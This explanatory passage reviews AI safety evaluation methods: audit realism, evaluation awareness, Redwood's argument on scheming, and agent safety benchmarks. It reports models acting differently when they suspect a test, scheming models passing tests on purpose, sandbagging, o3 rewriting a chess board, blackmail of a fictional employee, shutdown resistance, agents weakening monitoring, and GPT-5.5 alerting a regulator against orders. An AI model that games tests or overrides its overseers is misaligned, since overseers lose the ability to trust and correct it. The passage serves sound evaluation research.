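The discriminator, a second copy of GPT-5.4, received the shared start of a session and two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, the discriminator chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. The discriminator's error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

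A result near 50% could also mean that the discriminator is weak. The 11.6% is evidence against this, because it shows that the discriminator can recognise a poor simulation. But the researchers tuned the instructions for both the simulator and the discriminator over eight rounds, so a discriminator that wasn't used in the tuning would be a better check.

OpenAI also compared rates of misbehaviour directly. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions with simulated tools, the rates were close to the real ones. OpenAI describes them as only just within the error bars, so moderate differences are still possible.

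### An old public reference

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's logs, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to share their chats. These conversations are an odd sample of current use. In about two-thirds of those the researchers drew, the user sent no more than two messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

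WildChat still worked better than one might expect. Williams and colleagues report an average error of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat data also correctly showed which of two models misbehaved less often in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

The average hides large differences between kinds of misbehaviour. For the six most closely related to agents' work, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task, Sheahan and Carroll found raw errors about 37 times larger than for the rest. A tester who used WildChat to check the payment agent would be relying on it where its errors are largest.

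They also ranked models from several companies by how often they misbehaved on WildChat prompts. Eleven of the models also appeared in a ranking based on invented high-stakes scenarios, and for those models the two rankings were almost identical (a correlation of 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll point out that both rankings may mainly reflect ordinary failings, such as inventing facts or following instructions badly. Two tests can agree because they share a limitation, so comparing tests with each other can't replace comparing them with real use.

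The choice of real data can matter just as much. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examines two collections of real coding sessions for cases in which an agent weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission. The rate of severe cases was 1.9% in one collection (4,990 sessions) and 0.0% in the other (3,671 sessions). Chance can't plausibly explain the gap. A test that gave a rate of 1% would appear to understate the real rate if compared with the first collection and greatly overstate it if compared with the second.

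### Realism win rate

A test that can't replay real conversations can still be designed to resemble them. The *realism win rate* measures how closely it does. A judge sees a test transcript and a real one and picks the one that looks more realistic. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the test transcript, so it should be about 50% if the judge can't tell them apart.

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) used this measure to improve Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool. The team included researchers from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. In a Petri audit, an auditor model makes up a scenario, plays the user and invents the results of the target model's tool calls. The reference was 20 WildChat conversations and 20 sessions from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The judge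 was a copy of the target model.

One of their techniques, *critique refinement*, spends more computation on each of the auditor's moves:

1. The auditor drafts its next message or tool result.
2. A copy of the target model explains how to make the draft look more like real use.
3. The auditor rewrites the draft, and a copy of the target picks the more realistic version.
4. The auditor repeats this twice for each of four drafts, and the four survivors compete in a knockout.

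The researchers ran 149 scenarios on four targets. The table shows the realism win rates. The costs come from a subset of 50 scenarios and exclude the extra expense caused by a caching fault in the researchers' software.

| Target | Standard audit (%) | With refinement (%) | Cost (standard audit = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 26 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 7 | 23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 6 | 18 |
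| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14 | 23 | 29 |

Refinement helped with every target, but it cost about 20 times as much or more, and even Sonnet 4.6 still picked out the real transcript in about three-quarters of pairs.

The rates for different targets aren't comparable, because each target is its own judge. In a related experiment, the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked even standard audits above real transcripts 66% of the time. This result reflects Haiku's ability to recognise a test more than the quality of the audits.

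The other technique, DISH, runs the target inside a real coding harness, so it gets the same system prompt, tools and reminders as in normal use. On 24 coding scenarios, half of them rewordings of the other half, DISH raised Sonnet 4.6's rate from 9% to 21%. The rates for four other models rose by 1 to 3 points. Only the gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. Combining DISH with refinement gave the highest rate for every model.

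These audits are recognisable partly because of their subject, since few real users ask a coding agent to sabotage a competitor. To remove this difference, the researchers started audits with the first messages of 50 real coding sessions and compared each audit with the original session. Even with the better of the two techniques, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 chose the audit over the original in fewer than 20% of comparisons, so an unusual task is not the only thing that makes audits recognisable.

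### Behaviour in the refined audits

Refinement also changed what the models did. In the standard audits, the auditor typically announced the harmful purpose and Sonnet 4.6 refused. In the refined ones, the harmful step was part of routine work for someone who seemed legitimate, and Sonnet often went along with it. The number of transcripts with a clear case of Sonnet doing so rose from 4 to 19.

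One scenario casts the model as the shopping assistant of an illegal drug market. In the standard audit, the system prompt makes this explicit and the user asks for MDMA. Sonnet refused nine times. In the refined audit, the system prompt reads like that of an ordinary online shop, and the user asks for sellers with solid reviews. Sonnet searched, returned a ranked table of sellers, and did not object until one turn later. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 refused in both audits.

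GPT-5.5's average score for concerning behaviour, by contrast, fell. Much of its bad behaviour in the standard audits was drastic action that nobody had requested. For example, as the monitoring system of a power station, it found falsified emissions reports and alerted the regulator against orders. In the refined audit, there was no order to stand down and the plant manager was reachable, so GPT-5.5 raised one authorised alert and left the decision to management.

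The refined audits were more realistic than the standard audits, but they were also less blunt, longer and slower to reach the harmful request. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that the standard audits hid Sonnet's true behaviour because Sonnet recognised them as tests. Sonnet may have helped the drug buyer because it didn't recognise the test, or because it was slower to recognise the drug market. In many of the other cases, Sonnet had already flagged the problem in its reasoning, which suggests it didn't simply fail to notice. To isolate the effect of realism, testers would have to keep the request and the pressure the same and change only the clues that Sonnet is being tested.

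Refinement sometimes removes the situation an audit was meant to test. A judge rated from 0 to 1 how well each audit carried out its scenario, and the average fell from 0.88 to 0.73 when GPT-5.5 was the target. An audit that never reaches the risky moment will look realistic and produce no bad behaviour. But this doesn't explain GPT-5.5's improvement, which was about as large in the audits that stuck closely to their scenarios.

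### Separate transcripts for choosing and scoring

Instead of refining each move, testers could spend the money on more attempts and keep the most realistic one. Ahlqvist and colleagues tried this by letting the auditor go back and start new branches, and by raising the total number of turns from 30 to 235. For Sonnet 4.6, the median audit had eight branches.

The most realistic of eight branches will look good partly by luck. To keep that luck out of the score, the researchers split the 20 real transcripts they used here into halves, using one half to choose the branch and the other to score it. They averaged the result over all 63,504 splits in which each half had equal numbers of WildChat and Claude Code transcripts.

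| Target | Standard audit (%) | Best branch, same transcripts (%) | Best branch, separate transcripts (%) | With refinement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.9 | 25.8 | 17.6 | 27.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 5.5 |

Choosing the best branch seems to more than double Opus 4.8's rate when the same transcripts are used to choose the branch and measure its rate. With separate transcripts for each step, Opus 4.8's improvement disappears, while about half of Sonnet 4.6's remains.

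Critique refinement has a similar problem, because one copy of the target helps to shape the audit and another copy then scores it. The audits might only have become better suited to that model's judgements. To check this, the researchers had GPT-5.5 judge the coding audits of Opus 4.8, and Opus 4.8 judge those of GPT-5.5. The rates changed, but both techniques still beat the standard audits. This check covers only the coding scenarios and two models.

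The researchers also tested why the audits of GPT-5.5 drifted from their scenarios. GPT-5.5 was the target, wrote the criticism and picked the winning drafts, and any of these roles could have caused the drift. The researchers replaced it with Opus 4.8 in one role at a time, and the audits returned to their scenarios only when Opus wrote the criticism. GPT-5.5's criticism had mentioned the scenario's specific goal in about 9% of cases, compared with 49% for Opus. The experiment used only ten scenarios, chosen because they had the worst drift.

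### Clues in the file format

A judge can also distinguish test transcripts from real ones by their formatting. The judge in this study read each transcript as JSON, a text format that stores data under named keys. If real transcripts listed the conversation first and test transcripts listed the system prompt first, the judge could sort them perfectly by key order alone. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore put the keys of the Claude transcripts in a standard order, then repeated the comparison with another order. The win rates changed, especially for Opus 4.7, but DISH still did better than the standard audits.

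They also removed the system prompts, tool definitions and reminders that DISH adds. The advantage of DISH remained for most models. It disappeared for Gemini 3.5 Flash, so for that model the advantage had come entirely from the added material.

If every real transcript is harmless, a judge can also assume that any transcript with misconduct is a test. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) avoids this by including 10 sessions with misbehaviour among its 30 real reference sessions. Each audit continues a real session, so the researchers can also compare the continuation's win rate with the original session's. The original session's rate is a fairer standard than 50%, because some real sessions already look odd.

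### Small and private references

The sample of real use is small, at 40 transcripts. Comparing each of them with 149 audits gives 5,960 comparisons, but more audits can't make the sample more representative. The 20 coding sessions came from a pool donated by four research fellows in AI safety, whose work is not typical. Testers can estimate how much each person's transcripts affect the win rate by leaving out one person's at a time and recalculating it.

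The win rate isn't a consistent scale either. When the researchers re-created real coding tasks with Opus 4.7, standard audits beat the real sessions slightly more often than DISH audits did (15.8% against 13.6%). But when the judge compared the two kinds of audit directly, it preferred DISH 59.2% of the time. Which test looks more realistic can therefore depend on what the testers compare it with.

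Privacy limits access to better references. The fellows donated their sessions for internal use only, so outsiders can't rerun that half of the comparison. OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models, and it excluded business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. People who opt out may well discuss more sensitive matters, and OpenAI never checked the forecasts against their conversations.

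Publishing the data would solve one problem, but developers might then train new models on it. A reference stays held out only as long as nobody builds a test or a model with it, so testers need fresh data from time to time. Fresh data is also more relevant. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week within one model than between models, although changes to ChatGPT's system prompt may have caused some of that variation.

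### Zero failures in 300 runs

Suppose the company checks 300 real invoices and finds no unauthorised payments. The true rate could still be well above zero. If it is *p* and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability is only 5%:

(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 300 runs, the bound is 1.0%. If the company handles 50,000 such invoices a year, that would allow up to about 500 unauthorised payments a year. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 runs without a failure.

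The runs also have to be independent. Suppose the 300 runs are 30 repetitions of each of 10 invoices, and the agent always does the same thing with the same invoice. The company then has only 10 independent results, and the bound is 26%.

Even OpenAI's samples are too small for the rarest failures. OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

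Testers can get more from a limited number of runs by concentrating on risky cases. If 1% of invoices come with threats and the agent makes no unauthorised payments in 300 runs on such invoices, they contribute at most about 0.01 percentage points to the overall rate of unauthorised payments. These runs don't measure how the agent handles the other 99%, and they won't catch a failure in a kind of case that nobody thought to include.

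The bound also assumes that the testers would have noticed a failure. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misaligned behaviour and found none. Their conclusion that no new kind occurs in more than about 0.003% of replies assumes that the search finds anything that appears at least ten times. Their evidence is that the same kind of search would have found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1. That is one positive control, and a fairly easy one because the behaviour was common.

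### Realistic transcripts and equal behaviour

Making a test look much more realistic doesn't necessarily change what the model does. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. In audits for reward hacking, in which a model games the scoring of a task instead of doing it, the realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of hacking didn't change significantly.

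Conversely, a judge might find a transcript entirely convincing even though the model behaves differently than it would in real use, because the simulated supplier gives up too soon or the bank never rejects a transfer. A win rate of 50% means that one judge couldn't tell the transcripts apart. It doesn't establish whether the agent makes the same decisions as it would in real use, which is what the company wants to know.

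The only direct evidence for that comes from comparing the decisions themselves, which takes a lot of data. Suppose the payment agent attempts unauthorised payments in 5% of 200 test runs and 5% of 200 real invoices. The 90% interval for the difference runs from −3.6 to +3.6 points, too wide to show equivalence within a 2-point margin. To meet that margin, the company would need about 650 test runs and 650 real invoices, even if the observed rates still matched exactly.

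## What passing the controls shows

Suppose the payment test passes every control. The judge catches all the scripted payments, the agent completes its benign twins, rewording the supplier's email changes few results, and the unsafe labels follow the bank logs when testers shuffle them. The score is still 95%. To conclude that the agent's safe behaviour is real, the company has to accept four premises:

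1. Each control removes the explanation it targets.
2. The explanations on the testers' list are the only ones.
3. The agent treats the control and the original task alike, apart from the intended change.
4. The result carries over to deployment.

If the company is 90% sure of each premise, the chance that all four are true could be as low as 60%, because the four 10% chances of error may not overlap. A false premise wouldn't mean the agent is unsafe, but the controls would no longer justify the conclusion.

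### Partial controls and unlisted explanations

Controls usually limit how much an explanation could account for without ruling it out, and that can be enough. If the pipeline records the scripted payment in 50 of 50 runs, it probably misses fewer than 5.8% of such payments. Even at a 5.8% miss rate, the agent's ten recorded payments would give an estimated total of fewer than eleven. Missed payments are therefore not a serious worry, provided the agent's payments are no harder to detect than the script's.

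Readers can also take a passed control to show more than it does. DeceptionBench, a benchmark, reports 97.1% agreement between its judge and human raters. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, audited the benchmark and found that 18% of its scenario prompts lacked the facts needed to decide whether an answer was deceptive. High agreement is evidence that the judge rates answers much as people do, but it doesn't show that the ratings are correct when both the judge and the raters lacked the necessary facts.

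Nobody can prove that a list of explanations is complete. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers in the 1970s long believed that apes were learning sign language. The psychologist Herb Terrace shared that hope for his chimpanzee, Nim. But when he reviewed recordings of every interaction between Nim and his trainers, he found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

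Terrace found the explanation in the raw records. People testing AI have also found a faulty scheming detector and missing answer options by reading transcripts. The payment testers could read a random sample of safe runs and ask why each one was safe. If they can explain all 60 runs in a sample, unlisted causes probably account for fewer than 5% of the safe runs. But this works only for causes that leave a trace in the transcript.

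### When the test causes the safe behaviour

An agent may decline to pay because it suspects it is being tested. The safe behaviour is then real, but the test caused it. This is the main threat from *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. This problem can make the last two premises fail together.

Comparing a risky task with a benign twin may not distinguish good judgement from caution triggered by suspicion of a test. The risky task has a threatening supplier and an absent manager, which makes it look like a test. Its twin has an approved invoice and looks like ordinary work. An agent that is careful only when it suspects a test could refuse the first payment and make the second, which would look like excellent evidence of good judgement.

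Let *q* be the share of test runs in which the agent suspects a test, and *r* the same share in deployment. Let *u*ₛ be its unsafe rate when it suspects a test and *u*ₙ its unsafe rate when it doesn't. If the cases are otherwise the same, then:

- unsafe rate in the test = *q* *u*ₛ + (1 − *q*)*u*ₙ
- unsafe rate in deployment = *r* *u*ₛ + (1 − *r*)*u*ₙ
- gap = (*q* − *r*)(*u*ₙ − *u*ₛ)

Suppose the agent suspects a test in 80% of test runs and never in deployment, and makes unauthorised payments 1% of the time when suspicious and 21% of the time otherwise. Its unsafe rate is 5% in the test and 21% in deployment.

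An agent's behaviour in tests differs from its behaviour in real use only if it suspects it is being tested more often during tests than during real use, and that suspicion changes what it does. Evidence that models can recognise tests is therefore not enough to show that their safety scores are wrong.

### Whether models recognise tests

Recent models are very good at telling tests from real use when researchers ask them to, as OpenAI found with GPT-5.2. Summerfield and colleagues object that classifying a transcript on request is different from noticing one's own situation. They compare equating the two to claiming that an image classifier knows whether its computer is indoors because it can sort indoor photographs from outdoor ones.

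Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a distinction between real use and evaluation in the internal activity of six open models, without asking the models about it. They took 16 pairs of prompts, in which the model was talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator, and used the average difference in internal activity to define a direction. They then tested whether activity along that direction separated real chats from questions in an honesty benchmark. In every model, at least one layer separated them clearly better than chance (an AUROC above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5).

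Real chats and benchmark questions differ in many ways, though, so the models may only be detecting the format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) separated a prompt's format from its purpose, and some models that had seemed to recognise tests then did worse, because they had largely been detecting the format.

This dispute matters less for the payment test than it seems to. If an agent is more careful with anything formatted like a benchmark, the company will overestimate the agent's safety whether or not the agent has any concept of a test.

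### Whether test cues change refusals

*Evaluation Faking* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave 17 models 313 forbidden requests inside a role-play jailbreak. In one condition, the system prompt announced a formal safety evaluation and described its theme, scoring and possible consequences. Another model read the written reasoning and recorded whether it mentioned a test. The table shows results for six of the models, in per cent.

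| Model | Safe, no notice | Safe, with notice | Mentions a test, no notice | Mentions a test, with notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55 | 100 | 3 | 94 |
| Mistral Large | 3 | 78 | 0 | 74 |
| QwQ-32B | 9 | 40 | 12 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | 34 | 6 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Some of these effects are very large, but the notice tells the model what the testers are measuring as well as that it is being tested, which comes close to telling it what to do. Recognising a test may have little effect by itself. When DeepSeek-R1's prompt only gave background on safety evaluations and encouraged it to consider whether it was in one, its reasoning mentioned a test in 55% of cases, but only 2% of its answers were safe.

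Shorter cues have smaller and less consistent effects. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* tested several on 35 open models, and 21 of 140 comparisons were significant. Calling a harmful request hypothetical raised compliance by up to 30 percentage points. Calling it graded lowered compliance by 5 to 6 points, and so did calling it real. A tester who compared only the "graded" cue with no cue would conclude that these models behave better in tests, when they may become more careful after any serious-sounding statement.

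Testers therefore need a deployment cue and a neutral cue as well as an evaluation cue. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) uses all three and also controls for paraphrasing. In a pilot with models from four families, only OLMo-3-Instruct refused more often under the evaluation cue than under the deployment cue. Its base model showed the opposite pattern.

A model may also be reacting to being watched. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), a study of four models in six languages, includes a cue stating that the service logs responses for quality purposes, without mentioning a test. This control is useful because companies log real conversations too. If an agent is careful because its responses are logged, its good behaviour could well carry over to deployment.

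Some figures for newer models come from a weak source, *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, an unreviewed post that the automated filter of the online forum LessWrong rejected. Its author told models that safety researchers would review their answers and compare them with deployment behaviour. Qwen3-235B's refusal rate then rose by about 5 points, Claude Opus 4.7's fell by about 7 points, and GPT-5.5's did not change.

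GPT-5.5's result could mean that it behaves the same in tests and in real use, or that it recognised the prompts as tests even without the notice, since they came from existing alignment tests. Adding a notice to an obvious test can't reveal much. A better experiment would add it to replays of real conversations, where the model has little other reason to suspect a test.

As with changes of wording, the direction of the effect differs between models, so testers have to measure it for each one.

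### What the written reasoning reveals

Discarding runs in which the model writes that it may be in a test may not solve the problem, because a model can also react to a test without mentioning it. In one case that Heidari and colleagues cite, an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned testing too often.

In Heidari and colleagues' six models, at least 93.9% of outputs contained no sign of evaluation awareness. The internal signal hardly predicted which outputs did, with a correlation below 0.19 in every model. These low correlations are weaker evidence of a mismatch than they appear, because if only 6% of outputs have a non-zero rating, even a perfect match would give a rank correlation of about 0.41. Still, in four of the six models the signal predicted them no better than a random direction.

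Removing the mention of testing doesn't reliably isolate its effect either. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) had Qwen3-32B continue its reasoning with or without a sentence about being in a test. Among continuations that didn't go on to mention testing, the model refused 44.9% of the time with one type of sentence and 32.9% without it. The paper warns against reading the difference as the sentence's effect. The filter kept runs where the model had thought about a test and moved on in one group, and runs where it had never engaged with the idea in the other. Isolating the effect would probably require suppressing such thoughts throughout the run.

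Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, did something close to this:

1. They collected reasoning that mentioned a test and compared the activity of each of the model's neurons in those sentences with its activity in the rest of the reasoning.
2. They picked the 5,000 neurons with the largest differences.
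3. While the model generated new answers, they held these neurons at their average level from the sentences that didn't mention a test.
4. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen neurons, matched in number and position in the network.

Across several models and benchmarks, the share of runs that mentioned a test fell from 12.6–51.8% to at most 1.4%. The random neurons had little effect. In QwQ-32B, refusals also fell, even in runs that never mentioned a test, and the written mentions explained only 4% to 10% of the drop. Discarding the runs with a mention would therefore have left most of the effect in the data.

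The rest of the drop isn't necessarily due to silent awareness, because the chosen neurons also push the model towards refusal directly. When Feng and colleagues preserved that push, refusals recovered by about half of the drop, although mentions of a test stayed rare. So about half of the drop came from interfering with refusal itself. The random-neuron control couldn't have revealed this, because it tests whether the choice of neurons matters, not whether those neurons have only one effect.

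### Models that try to pass

So far, this section has assumed that a model that suspects a test is merely more careful. A scheming model would behave well *in order* to pass. *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, argues that tests of behaviour provide only weak evidence against scheming. Redwood uses "behavioural red-teaming" to mean searching hard for inputs that make a model do something very bad.

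The argument uses the *Bayes factor*, here the probability of the test result if the model isn't scheming, divided by its probability if the model is. Suppose a developer wants a procedure that blocks 95% of scheming models and only 10% of the others. A pass then has a Bayes factor of 0.90/0.05 = 18, or about 20 in Redwood's rounding. Redwood thinks behavioural tests might achieve a factor of 2, but that 10 would be hard to reach. If the developer initially puts the probability of scheming at 20%, a pass lowers it to 1.2% with a Bayes factor of 20, but only to 11% with a factor of 2.

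The factor is low because a capable schemer could behave well whenever it might be in a test, or misbehave so rarely that testers would probably see nothing. Either way, its record would look like an honest model's. But if testers search hard enough for bad behaviour, they can find inputs that make almost any model misbehave, and then they can't tell what the misbehaviour means.

Running more tests of the same kind wouldn't help much. Let *s* be the probability that a scheming model passes the full set of tests and controls. The Bayes factor of a pass can't exceed 1/*s*. If *s* is 50%, the limit is 2, even after a million runs. For a limit of 20, the developer would have to make sure a schemer had at most a 5% chance of passing.

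The weak point in this argument is that nobody has measured *s*, and Redwood's factor of 2 is a judgement. Researchers could train models to scheme and test those, but Redwood doubts that anyone could extrapolate from them with enough confidence. The argument also assumes a model that can work out such a strategy and follow it reliably in every run. Redwood considers this fairly likely for the first AI systems powerful enough to transform society, which is a much stronger claim than saying the same of an agent that pays invoices today.

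### Claims that the controls can settle

Most safety claims aren't about scheming. An agent that misreads an approval date or gives in to a threatening supplier isn't hiding anything, and ordinary tests are a good way to find such failures. The claim that an agent rarely makes unauthorised payments when suppliers press it is narrower than the claim that it has no hidden aims, and closer to what the company needs to know.

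Some of the controls also work whatever the agent's motives are. The scripted payer measures the judge, so the agent can't influence the result. A benign twin in which the bank log shows a completed payment proves that the agent can pay, because a model can hide an ability but can't fake a real transfer. (A failed twin is less informative for the same reason.)

Redwood Research accepts part of this reply. It thinks simple tests might catch careless schemers and that a bad enough result could be extremely strong evidence of scheming, so it recommends some behavioural testing as part of a broader plan. Failing a test can be very informative even when passing it isn't.

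Realistic tests make a pass more informative. If a model can't distinguish the test from real use, *q* equals *r* and the gap disappears, so a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test would have to behave equally well with real users. OpenAI's replays of real conversations come close to this, but most tests of agents that use tools are still easy for the model to recognise.

Records from deployment help because the company doesn't have to guess how the agent would behave there. Like realistic tests, they can still miss rare failures. The company can have an employee approve every transfer, which limits the damage even if the agent's good record is misleading. Redwood prefers such safeguards, and evidence that a model is incapable of the harm, to any argument that the model has good intentions.

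### Evidence for misbehaviour

Apparently unsafe behaviour can also be an artefact, so reports of scheming need the same controls. Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that studies of scheming often rely on anecdotes and lack control conditions. They also consider the theory weak and say the language used too readily implies beliefs and intentions.

One example from Summerfield and colleagues is a well-known study of *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance. The researchers instructed models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous knowledge, and the models did, so the result can't show whether they were sandbagging or following instructions. Another study, of models playing chess, counted unexpected moves as cheating, though these might only be bad moves. Summerfield and colleagues do accept that OpenAI's o3 often cheated, because it tried to rewrite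 the board in 74% of games.

They also suggest what is in effect a benign twin for claims of misbehaviour. In some studies, researchers tell a model to finish its task no matter what and also to shut down, then report that it sometimes resists shutdown. In the benign twin, they would tell a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. If the model wavers just as often about desserts, conflicting instructions explain the shutdown result without invoking self-preservation.

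Researchers who study scheming have replied that the criticism is too broad. Sören Mindermann, a co-author of a study in which models blackmailed a fictional employee, told Transformer that it applies more selectively than a quick reading suggests (*Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*). Summerfield and colleagues themselves say that not every criticism applies to every paper. Aengus Lynch, the blackmail study's lead author, said the team closed off harmless options until blackmail was the best way for the model to reach its goal, but that the model could always have accepted being replaced.

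Lynch's defence works for the claim that a model is capable of blackmail, because one well-controlled case is enough to show that. It doesn't work for a claim about how often models blackmail people, because the team built the scenario to produce blackmail. The same limit applies to safety claims, since an agent that behaves well in one carefully constructed scenario has shown only that it can behave well, not how often it does.

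Gupta and colleagues likewise want the evidence to match the claim. They distinguish claims about what a model does, claims about the practical impact of that behaviour, and claims about the internal mechanism that causes it. Even claims about behaviour can be fragile. When they rescored the same answers with different judges and slightly different thresholds, the rate of misaligned answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

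They also ran a placebo test for studies in which training on narrow, harmful data makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but unusual material. 5.88% of its coherent answers were misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.52% after training on toilet-related themes. Researchers who find 6% misaligned answers after training on harmful data therefore can't attribute all of them to the harm in the data.

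*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that could leave developers unable to predict or steer an AI system. Three raters judged whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered the whole of it, and would generalise to real use. Some studies addressed several properties, so there were 25 assessments in total. On generalising to real use, 24 were rated "caution", one "insufficient", and none "reasonable".

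The review rates six of the eight properties, including strategic deception and self-preservation, as "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the risk. Uuk and colleagues argue that weak evidence of an irreversible harm is a reason to collect better evidence rather than to dismiss the concern. They also point out that a fully realistic test of the most dangerous abilities may be too dangerous to run.

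The review rates situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, as "weakly implausible". This offers only limited reassurance about evaluation awareness, because the rating covers much more than recognising tests and is based on models available by mid-2025. It is also the least stable rating in the review, and more generous scoring could change it to "weakly plausible".

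### Agreement with outside measures

If a benchmark measured safety in general, models that did well on it should also do well on other safety benchmarks and behave safely elsewhere. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) checked this with up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. It audited four benchmarks for agents, one of which only five models completed. The other three were R-Judge, in which a model labels stored transcripts as safe or unsafe; InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions planted in its material; and AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks.

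R-Judge failed a simple null test. Its main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe transcripts found). A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to *π*, the share of transcripts that are unsafe. Its score is therefore:

F1 = 2*π*/(1 + *π*)

With *π* = 0.527, this gives 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe transcripts from unsafe ones to some extent.

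The three benchmarks also ranked the same 18 models very differently. Llama 3.1 8B was the safest on AgentHarm, scoring 0.89 out of 1, but it recognised only 4% of R-Judge's safe transcripts as safe, the lowest share of any model. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so this small model may have scored well partly because it couldn't complete the tasks. That can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral Nemo did slightly worse on a test of scientific knowledge but scored only 0.35 on AgentHarm.

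Wang and colleagues then compared the scores with three outside measures: success on customer-service tasks, avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and resisting jailbreaks. The table shows rank correlations after adjusting for the models' general knowledge.

| Benchmark score | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge (safe transcripts recognised) | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
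| InjecAgent | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

Only the correlation of 0.72 is statistically significant. It is good evidence that AgentHarm measures willingness to comply with harmful requests, but not that it measures safety in general, because the jailbreak test also measures harmful compliance. Two models had no AgentHarm score because they couldn't complete its tasks. If both had scored 0.90, the confidence interval would have included zero.

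The other correlations don't show that the benchmarks are unrelated to safe behaviour elsewhere. With about 20 models, the study could reliably detect only correlations with task success of roughly 0.62 or more, and it had about a one-in-three chance of detecting the R-Judge correlation of 0.37 if it was real. To detect a correlation of 0.3 reliably, researchers would need about 85 models, and probably more, because models from the same developer tend to resemble one another. Also, none of the outside measures records harm in deployment.
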